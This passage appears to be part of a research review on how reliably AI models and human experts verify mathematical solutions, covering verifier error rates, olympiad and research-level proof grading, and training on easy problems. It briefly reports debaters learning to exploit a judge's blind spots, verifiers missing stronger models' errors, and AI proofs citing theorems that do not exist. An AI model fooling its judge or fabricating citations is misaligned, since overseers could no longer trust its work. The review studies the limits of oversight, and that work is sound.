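The true negative rate depended much more on the solver. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The problems were the same for both solvers, because the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the verifiers showed a similar decline.

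Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic slips or stop without giving an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 incorrect solutions for these faults and found them less often in solutions from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves fewer obvious signs of error.

These rates are also far below the 96% or more in the solve-and-compare example above. A verifier that only compared answers would miss 83% of the strong solver's wrong answers only if it had reached most of the same wrong answers itself. It seems more likely that verifiers also follow the written solution and accept it when each step looks plausible.

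Wrong reference answers may exaggerate the decline. If a dataset records the wrong answer to a problem, a strong solver's correct solution counts as a mistake, and so does a verifier's decision to accept it. Such problems are especially likely to remain when researchers keep only those that every model sometimes gets "wrong".

Verifiers that were better at solving problems weren't much better at checking solutions to the hardest ones. On problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both checked solutions with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost in line with the verifier's own ability to solve them.

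Filtering solutions with a verifier can make a weak solver nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, since verifiers are most likely to miss the mistakes of the models that most need supervision.

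### What an acceptance is worth

Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions where they could. In practice, most solutions to a hard problem may be wrong. As the earlier example of an easy and a hard batch showed, this makes acceptances less trustworthy even if the verifier is no worse. If c is again the share of all solutions that are correct, then

share of accepted solutions that are correct = c × TPR / (c × TPR + (1 − c) × (1 − TNR)),

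where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Here are the results for 1,000 solutions and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7:

| Solutions that are correct | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Accepted solutions that are correct | Rejected solutions that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 60 | 92% | 64% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 75% | 88% |
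| 10% | 90 | 270 | 25% | 98% |
| 1% | 9 | 297 | 3% | 99.9% |

The verifier's rejections become more trustworthy down the table, even as its acceptances become less trustworthy. In the 10% row, only 10 of the 640 solutions it rejects are correct.

The same calculation is simpler with odds, because an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR). For this verifier, that factor is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so an acceptance raises the odds from 4:1 to 12:1 when 80% of solutions are correct, and from 1:9 to 1:3 when 10% are. Raising the odds from 1:9 to 12:1 with the same TPR would require a TNR of about 99.2%.

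*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports an extreme case. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs by a weaker model, GPT-OSS, for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had serious mistakes. GPT-5 rejected 41, a true negative rate of 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. A high true positive rate could not have improved that result, because there were no correct proofs to accept.

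### Hard2Verify

Most of the evidence so far comes from problems with a final answer. Proofs are harder to check because a verifier can't rely on solving the problem and comparing answers. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in *Hard2Verify*, using 80 recent problems from ten olympiad sources, including the IMO and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions.

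Fifty-two annotators judged all 1,860 steps using the official solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, or about 510 hours for all 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but the verifiers' published rates imply that only 42 solutions were correct at every step.

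Pandit and colleagues lead with a result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model. Its balanced F1 for finding the first wrong step was 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. They describe the lower score as well below random guessing, which they take to be 50. But a random guesser would seldom pick the right step in a nine-step solution, so it would score far below 50 on this task.

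The drop can't be attributed to problem difficulty alone, because Hard2Verify has much stronger solvers, more proofs and stricter marking than ProcessBench, as well as harder problems. In a comparison by solver, all three verifiers were best at catching mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. This agrees with the earlier finding about strong solvers, and wrong reference answers can't explain the result because people judged every step.

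Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting incorrect steps. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 14% of the incorrect ones, and Llama 3.3 70B rejected only 10% of the incorrect ones. On the answer-based problems, by contrast, greater difficulty mainly led verifiers to reject correct solutions. This may be because a verifier that gets a different short answer has a reason to reject the solution, whereas a verifier judging a proof may have nothing to compare, so it accepts arguments that look reasonable. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it at only one point, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

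At the level of whole solutions, these rates show the base-rate problem in real data:

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Incorrect solutions accepted (of 158) | Accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 25% |

If 80% of the solutions had been correct and Claude Sonnet 4 had kept the same two rates, about 90% of the solutions it accepted would have been correct instead of 39%.

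### Does Hard2Verify show that verifying is easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three solvers check its own solutions. They compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly (its "solve rate") with the share of steps on which its verdict matched the human one (its "verification rate"). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

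A checker that calls every step correct always has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. If six of the ten steps in a solution are correct, this checker agrees with the human verdict on those six, so both rates are 60%. A verification rate above the solve rate shows only that the model did better than a checker that accepts everything.

That is a very low standard. If c is now the share of steps that are correct, a verifier passes it whenever

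(1 − c) × TNR > c × (1 − TPR),

which means that it rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones. GPT-4.1 manages this over the full set of steps. It agrees with the human verdict on about 63% of them, compared with 58% for accepting everything, although it misses 86% of the wrong steps.

GPT-5 agrees on about 88% of the steps, far better than the trivial method. This doesn't show that checking is easier for it than solving, because the two percentages measure different things. Getting 58% of a proof's steps right doesn't mean solving 58% of the problem, since one bad step can invalidate the whole proof.

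Counting whole solutions would only reverse the problem. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions, 4 (6%) were fully correct, so a checker that rejected all 72 would be right 94% of the time, and verification would seem extremely easy. A more informative test would measure both the verifier's true positive rate and its true negative rate on problems it fails to solve.

### Results for 2026 models

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs with expert verdicts, at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam level. Judged only on its verdicts, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones.

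Solving clearly got harder at the doctoral level. All eleven models wrote fewer valid proofs there, by 17 percentage points on average. Kong and colleagues also report verification results for 91 proofs of 31 doctoral-level problems, which makes a rough comparison possible. The rates below are stricter than those above, because a separate model also checks whether the verifier's reasons match the experts':

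| Verifier | TPR, all 888 proofs | TPR, doctoral subset | TNR, all 888 proofs | TNR, doctoral subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 79% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 99% | 39% | 41% |

The true negative rate was higher on the doctoral subset for ten of the eleven models. The true positive rate fell for six models, with the largest drop for GPT-5.5, and rose for the other five. So harder problems again led some verifiers to reject more correct solutions, without making mistakes harder to catch.

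This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give. With only 91 proofs, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The doctoral problems also cover a different mix of subjects, and the researchers had already removed the proofs that a verifier found easy to judge. Models may also make cruder mistakes on doctoral problems, which would raise the true negative rate even if a given kind of mistake were harder to detect.

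GPT-5.5's wrongful rejections also seem to have a different cause from those of the 2024 and 2025 models. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected across the full set, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, treating ordinary omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious mistakes. This might be easier to fix than an inability to solve the problem, for example with clearer instructions about what a proof may leave out.

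Among the eleven models, those that wrote more valid proofs on the doctoral problems were generally better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But GPT-5.5, which rarely made reasoning errors in its own proofs, often missed them in other models' proofs.

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on expert annotations and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight verdicts were favourable. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81% to 79%. If the eight verdicts had been independent, the verifier would have rejected almost every invalid proof but accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. The changes were small because the verifier mostly gave the same verdict each time, so rerunning it is a poor substitute for checking proofs by a different method.

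For research-level proofs, the checking procedure may matter as much as the model that follows it. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three standard verifiers repeatedly accepted some invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over minor points. An agent that followed a stricter step-by-step procedure found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a checker that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

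A reference answer helps even when judging a whole written solution. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, chose competition problems with known answers partly because reliable checking of open-ended proofs needs the strongest models, which they found too expensive to use at scale. They had gpt-oss-120B compare the final answer with the reference and then check whether the argument was complete. On 200 solutions, its verdicts were 93.5% accurate, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after the researchers settled disagreements by hand. Without a reference answer, the same model rejected only 39% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is overall accuracy and the second is a true negative rate.

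### Help from a debate

In a debate, models argue for and against an answer, and a judge decides based on their arguments. Debate is meant to let a weak judge supervise a strong model by having another strong model point out its mistakes. This could help most with strong solvers' plausible mistakes, which ordinary verifiers often miss.

In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The fall could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the evidence for the gain is only slightly stronger (p = 0.044). These are averages over all the questions, so they can't show whether debate helps more with hard problems than with easy ones.

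*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics through debate, with a weaker judge. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the model's accuracy, measured only on final answers, levelled off below what training with reference answers achieved. Debaters learned to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than they learned to convince the judge of the true solution. The researchers expect models to learn to fool the judge unless the training restricts what debaters can do.

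*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. Of the methods studied, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between supervisor and supervised model.

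## How well people check solutions to easy and hard problems

Researchers usually score AI verifiers against human verdicts, and those verdicts contain errors too. There is much more evidence on how often expert checkers disagree than on how long they take, and few studies compare easy problems with hard ones.

In ProcessBench, annotators agreed less often about solutions to olympiad problems than about solutions to grade-school problems, but the olympiad solutions were also longer.

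### Short proofs in elementary mathematics

In *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of research-active mathematicians and beginning undergraduates as they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. Even the mathematicians sometimes seemed to disagree, although earlier research had suggested that mathematicians agree about proofs any of them could write. Disagreement may therefore not come mainly from how hard a problem is to solve. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features than the mathematicians did, which suggests that they paid less attention to the logic.

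Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the material was far below the level of their own work.

Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. It seems likely that both groups saw the same step and disagreed about whether it needed a justification. Careless reading is probably not the main explanation, because there is no obvious reason why one group should read less carefully. The mathematicians who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because one gap is enough to reject a proof, while a reader who accepts it has to be satisfied with every step.

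An invented example shows how such a disagreement can arise. To prove that the derivative of eˣ is eˣ, a student writes eˣ as the infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … and differentiates each term. The 1 becomes 0, x becomes 1, x²/2 becomes x, and x³/6 becomes x²/2, which gives the same sum again. The conclusion is true, but differentiating term by term does not work for every infinite sum. For example, sin x + (sin 4x)/4 + (sin 9x)/9 + … has a finite value for every x, but differentiating its terms gives cos x + cos 4x + cos 9x + …, which at x = 0 is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and grows without limit. A standard theorem shows that the method works for the student's sum. One mathematician may take that theorem for granted and accept the proof, while another may reject the proof because the student never mentions the theorem.

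Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. The mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about two unusual cases, a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that many colleagues might not share their view. The calculus argument may also have been a borderline case, so the split over it is weak evidence of how often experts disagree about ordinary undergraduate proofs.

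The standard can also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which were presented as the work of either other mathematicians or undergraduates. Judgments of the same argument changed with its supposed author. A reader may assume that a colleague knows how to fill a small gap, but want a student to fill it explicitly. It is unclear which of these standards a supervisor should apply to an AI model's proof.

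People agree even less about a proof's other qualities. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found wide disagreement about its precision and intricacy. Readers who disagree about how precise a proof is will probably also disagree about whether it is precise enough.

### Olympiad proofs

Olympiad markers avoid some of these arguments by using a marking scheme, which specifies how many points each part of a proof is worth. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite about 90.4% agreement between people who mark competition proofs only as correct or incorrect. The figure apparently comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts. If markers make mistakes equally often and independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time, but mistakes they share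 would not show up in this figure.

Agreement on an exact grade is much lower. For their own study, Ospanov and colleagues started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors in them:

1. They randomly chose a target grade from 0 to 7 for each solution.
2. They changed the solution so that it would lose the right number of points under the marking scheme, for example by using a lemma without justification.
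3. Two expert annotators independently graded the result.

This produced 48 graded solutions. The published percentages correspond to these differences between the two experts' grades:

| Difference | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 58% |
| 1 point | 13 | 27% |
| 2 points | 4 | 8% |
| 3 points or more | 3 | 6% |

The experts thus gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises each difference in grade by its square. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa between experts was 0.76, and none of the 20 AI models in the study matched the human grades that closely.

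Two experts can find the same fault in a proof and still give different grades, because they may disagree about how much of the later work deserves credit. The researchers penalized faults in fundamental parts of a proof more heavily because such faults can also reduce the points for later parts. A difference in grades therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one expert missed an error. In a second set, an AI model inserted the errors, and two experts graded a sample of 50 solutions. They gave the same grade only 51% of the time, but never differed by more than one point.

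Human graders therefore seem fairly reliable on olympiad proofs, at least when they have a marking scheme. Mathematicians disagreed substantially about a much easier piece of calculus, so a clear standard may matter more than the problem's difficulty, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. The USAMO study has only about eight solutions per problem, too few to show whether experts disagree more on harder problems.

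### How First Proof grades research mathematics

The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research that they have answered but whose answers they have not yet published. The organisers did not formally grade the first batch, in February 2026. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that six of the ten proofs by Google DeepMind's system seemed to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of the six.

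Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that the first batch taught them how hard it can be to check AI proofs. The models made mistakes that he would not expect from anyone who understood the terms they were using. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that a model's crucial mistake may be hidden in a tedious calculation. Experienced referees know where human authors tend to go wrong, but that knowledge may be less helpful for checking a model's proof.

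The second batch had a formal review, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four AI systems attempted ten problems, but a technical fault stopped one system from producing a solution to Problem 6, which left 39 solutions. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Two or three of them read each solution and recommended one of four ratings:

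- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining complaints are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work.
- *Reject*: there is no clear way to save the strategy.

The organisers told referees to recommend minor rather than major revisions if they were so confident that an expert could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible solution lower than this for bad writing or missing citations. The editors used the recommendations to reach one verdict on each solution and counted the top two ratings as passes.

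Before the test, the people who contributed the problems had also described how hard each one was:

| Problem | Contributors' estimate of solving difficulty | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | possibly years, but fairly quick with a related published proof | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Discrete probability | hard to judge | 1 of 4 |
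| 4. Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | three to four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | suitable for an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | not too long once you know the trick | 3 of 4 |
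| 10. Von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Seven problems had at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The estimates poorly predicted which problems the AI systems could solve. Two systems solved Problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, but none solved Problem 8 or Problem 10, which the contributors considered suitable for good graduate students. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, quotes Lauren Williams, another organiser, as saying that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but that she thought they were further from published work.

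### Whether referees disagreed more on harder problems

The editors' written summaries describe only two solutions that split the referees. Both referees of one solution to Problem 1 thought the mathematics was correct, but one recommended minor revisions and the other considered the solution essentially flawless. The referees of one solution to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. On Problem 6, which took its contributors the longest, the referees all judged two solutions correct and all rejected the third.

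This gives no sign that referees disagree more on problems that take longer to solve, but two splits are too few to rule it out. The contributors also described difficulty in different ways, so it isn't possible to rank all ten problems. The referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification, which may have prevented some disagreements. The editors assigned more referees to solutions that looked intricate, which made a split on those solutions more likely.

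The dispute over Problem 8 shows one way the difficulty of solving a problem can make a solution harder to check. The solution relied on a "fact" cited from the literature, but the literature didn't contain it. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, so checking the solution meant trying to solve part of the problem. They needed to know how hard the gap would be to fill, because that determined whether the solution would get major revisions or a rejection.

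Other bad solutions to hard problems were much easier to reject. One attempt at Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, began with two inequalities that could not be true. Doubling the length of every edge of the boxes multiplies the left side of each inequality by 2⁴ = 16 and the right side by 2⁵ = 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. The referee who pointed this out didn't need to know how to solve Problem 4.

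Correct solutions also varied in how hard they were to check, even for the same problem. Of the two systems' solutions to Problem 6, one referee called the first quite difficult to check line by line, while another said that checking any claim in the second took no more than a bit of looking back in the text. Problem 7 took its contributors the least time to solve, yet one correct solution was hard to verify because it barely indicated which of several standard methods it was using. Another used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it.

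### Routine steps in detail, the hard step asserted

Many of the AI solutions prove the routine parts in meticulous detail but rush through the hardest step, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments". One solution to Problem 9 includes an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A solution to Problem 8 covers easy material at length, then deals with the crucial step in one vague paragraph. The works it cites are important in the field but have nothing to do with the claim.

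*EternalMath* (2026), another benchmark of research-level mathematics, found a similar pattern. Researchers read 100 failed attempts and recorded 246 errors. In one common type, which they call "stop-too-early", the solution handles trivial preliminaries and then replaces the main technical step with vague statements.

A solution with a missing step can look better than it is. If 39 of 40 steps are right, most of what the checker reads is reassuring, but the missing step may be the only one that was hard to find. A checker who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to that step, but people usually know this because they have solved the problem or seen a solution. First Proof's referees were specialists, and they compared the AI solutions with the contributors' proofs in their comments. A supervisor would not have such a proof for an unsolved problem.

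False citations make errors harder to catch, because the checker may have to read other papers too. Two failed solutions to Problem 3 both rely on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the works they cite. The referees found a counterexample to one lemma and noted that even a slightly weaker version of another would settle an open conjecture. One attempt at Problem 4 cites a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, and easily deduces the result from it, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found the deduction short and valid.

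The mistake can also lie in a few words. A solution to Problem 5 cites a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero. Those exceptions were the problem's main difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to locate. So a referee panel's success on hard problems doesn't show that less specialised supervisors could do the same.

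### How long people take

Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how long the referees took, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. Thirty referees working for two days is 60 working days, and two or three reports on each of 39 solutions is 78 to 117 reports. If the referees did all their work at the meeting, each report took half to three quarters of a day on average, including discussion.

The contributors took from a few hours, for Problem 7, to several months, for Problem 6, but the referees had the same two days for both. Checking the solutions to Problem 6 therefore took far less time than solving it. For Problem 7, a referee could easily have spent longer on the four solutions than the contributors spent on the problem.

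This suggests that checking time rises much more slowly than solving time, at least for short proofs. The organisers chose problems with known proofs of at most eight pages and limited AI solutions to 12 pages, which excluded the proofs that would have taken longest to check. The two-day limit also kept referees from spending much longer on the harder problems, even if they needed to.

Annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade each solution to the olympiad-level problems in Hard2Verify, while the estimate for First Proof is at least half a day per solution. But the Hard2Verify annotators marked individual steps, and First Proof's referees also judged novelty, writing and citations, so the difference may have little to do with the problems.

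Studies of how mathematicians read suggest that length matters a good deal. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) tracked experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers and found no evidence that they skimmed the proofs first. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) asked experts and novices to check one proof and to understand another, and found negligible differences in how they read the two. Checking a proof may therefore involve much the same work as reading it for understanding.

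None of these studies plots checking time against solving difficulty. To do this properly, researchers would need solutions of similar length, with the same share correct at each level of difficulty.

In its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof tried to reduce the time referees waste on bad solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that incorrect solutions could receive negative scores, while blank submissions received zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1. If every correct solution scored 1 and every incorrect one −1, submitting a solution would raise a system's expected score only if the solution was more than 50% likely to be correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Siege submitted only five solutions, three of which were correct. Humanize, a system built on an open-weight model,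 solved none of the ten problems.

First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system. But the writing remained weak. About a third of the responses from ProofCouncil, the most successful system, had negative average scores for exposition. Better solvers will make checking easier only if their proofs also become easier to read.

### Errors in answer keys

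*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes First Proof's batch size of only ten problems to the cost of human checking. FrontierMath has hundreds of problems because a program can check their final answers against an answer key. Most of the human work then shifts to writing and checking the key.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many errors remained. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version in June addressed errors in 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* makes it possible to compare the tiers:

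| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Errors were no more common in Tier 4, although its problems are supposed to be much harder to solve. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so its error rate could easily differ from the underlying rate by seven percentage points, and the result isn't evidence that harder problems have fewer errors either. Even the easiest tier starts at about advanced undergraduate level, so the comparison can't show how often people make such errors on easy problems.

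The difference is clearer in the removals, as Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others. One possible reason is that people found mistakes in the hardest problems about as often as in the others but had more trouble repairing them. The count also includes only the errors that reviewers found, and Tier 4 may have contained more that they missed.

People also miss errors in statements much shorter than a proof. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a form that a proof assistant can read, and reviewed the translations by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found errors in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false as written, because the paper had left out an assumption.

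Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, which may be why the journal's referees had not flagged them. A specialist can fill in an obvious assumption without noticing that it is missing. This rarely causes trouble between specialists, but a proof assistant checks the statement exactly as written, and a model rewarded for proving it may also use the literal wording.

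## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones

Researchers have tried two ways of using labels on easy problems to improve a model's work on hard ones. They have trained a solver on easy problems and tested whether it also improved on hard ones, and they have trained a judge on easy problems and used it to score solutions to hard ones. The claim that this works well comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on models far weaker than today's.

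### Ten easy examples in a prompt

Hase and colleagues wanted to sort questions by how hard they are for people to label correctly. Having no direct measure of this, they used seven stand-ins:

- the school grade or level of the question
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
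- the number of reasoning steps
- how little probability four small language models gave to the right answer

These measures correlate only weakly with one another, so the researchers ran separate tests for different measures. The questions came from four public datasets, which also supplied the labels. ARC has school science questions, MMLU has high-school and college science and mathematics questions, and StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions. GSM8K has word problems, with two or three steps in the easy ones and six to eleven in the hard ones.

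The main model was Llama 2 70B, in its base version, which has had no training in following instructions. In most of the tests, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model itself. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on 160 examples, and fitting a simple classifier to the model's activations. They then tested the model only on hard questions and calculated the supervision gap recovered, the share of the gain from training on hard problems that training on easy problems also gives:

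supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on nothing.

Suppose a model answers 40% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 52% with easy examples and 55% with hard ones. The easy examples then recover 12 of the 15 points gained with hard ones, or 80%. A model that scores 5%, 9% and 10% also recovers 80%, although it still fails 91% of the hard questions with easy examples. The measure compares the two kinds of training but doesn't show whether either is good enough.

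It is also unstable when training helps only a little. If hard examples raise accuracy by 5 points, an error of one point in the score for easy examples changes the result by 20 percentage points. The paper's main results have this problem:

| Dataset | Measure of hardness | Hard questions | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grade | 1,588 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | expert rating | 1,588 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
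| ARC | kind of thinking | 1,588 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | high school or college | 603 | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 427 | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | reasoning steps | 333 | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Hase and colleagues summarise this as 70% to 100%, which is a fair description of the estimates, but only the ARC intervals for grade and kind of thinking exclude figures below 70%. For GSM8K, the only dataset containing only mathematics problems, the true figure could be from a fifth to all of the gain. Hase and colleagues also call the results statistically significant, although those for MMLU and StrategyQA have p-values of 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

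The researchers think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This must be at least partly right. Across all GSM8K problems, not just the hard ones, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 5% with no examples to 56% with eight, and eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic. The examples may mostly have shown the model how to lay out an answer. To test this, the researchers wrote trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so the format was not the whole explanation. But they ran this test on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its working and the format might matter more.

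Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included some of the test questions. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out. If the model had memorised the answers to hard questions, easy examples might be enough to make it produce them.

### Easier examples and noisier labels

Easier training questions seem to help less. On a test of college-level questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap, grade 8 science questions 74%, and grade 3 questions 57%. If the intervals for the last two figures are as wide as the one for the high-school examples, the fall from 74% to 57% could be due to chance, but Hase and colleagues saw some decline with their other training methods too. Even so, training on questions for eight-year-olds gave more than half the benefit of training on college questions.

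Those comparisons assume that the hard labels are as accurate as the easy ones. In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the MMLU training questions, giving the hard set twice the error rate of the easy set. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the classifier trained on easy questions did better on hard test questions than the one trained on hard questions. If a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, training on easy questions also usually gave better results for the same money. So a supervisor who makes many mistakes on hard questions may do better to label only easy ones, at least when each label is the letter of a multiple-choice option.

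### Outcome and process reward models

Sun and colleagues doubted that training a solver on easy problems would be enough, because earlier work had often found that such solvers failed on hard ones. They expected a judge to do better, reasoning that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They trained judges, called reward models, on MATH levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions at all five levels.

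An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer matches the reference answer, and its score for a new solution is its prediction at the last token. A process reward model is trained on a label for every step, so it needs much more detailed supervision, but it can identify where a solution goes wrong. It might also transfer better from easy problems to hard ones, because a hard problem often has more steps rather than harder ones, and a model trained on many correct uses of the quadratic formula can recognise another in a longer solution.

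A process reward model gives a score for each step, and the researchers have to combine these scores. Here are five invented attempts at a problem whose answer is 12:

| Attempt | Final answer | Scores for the three steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.16 |

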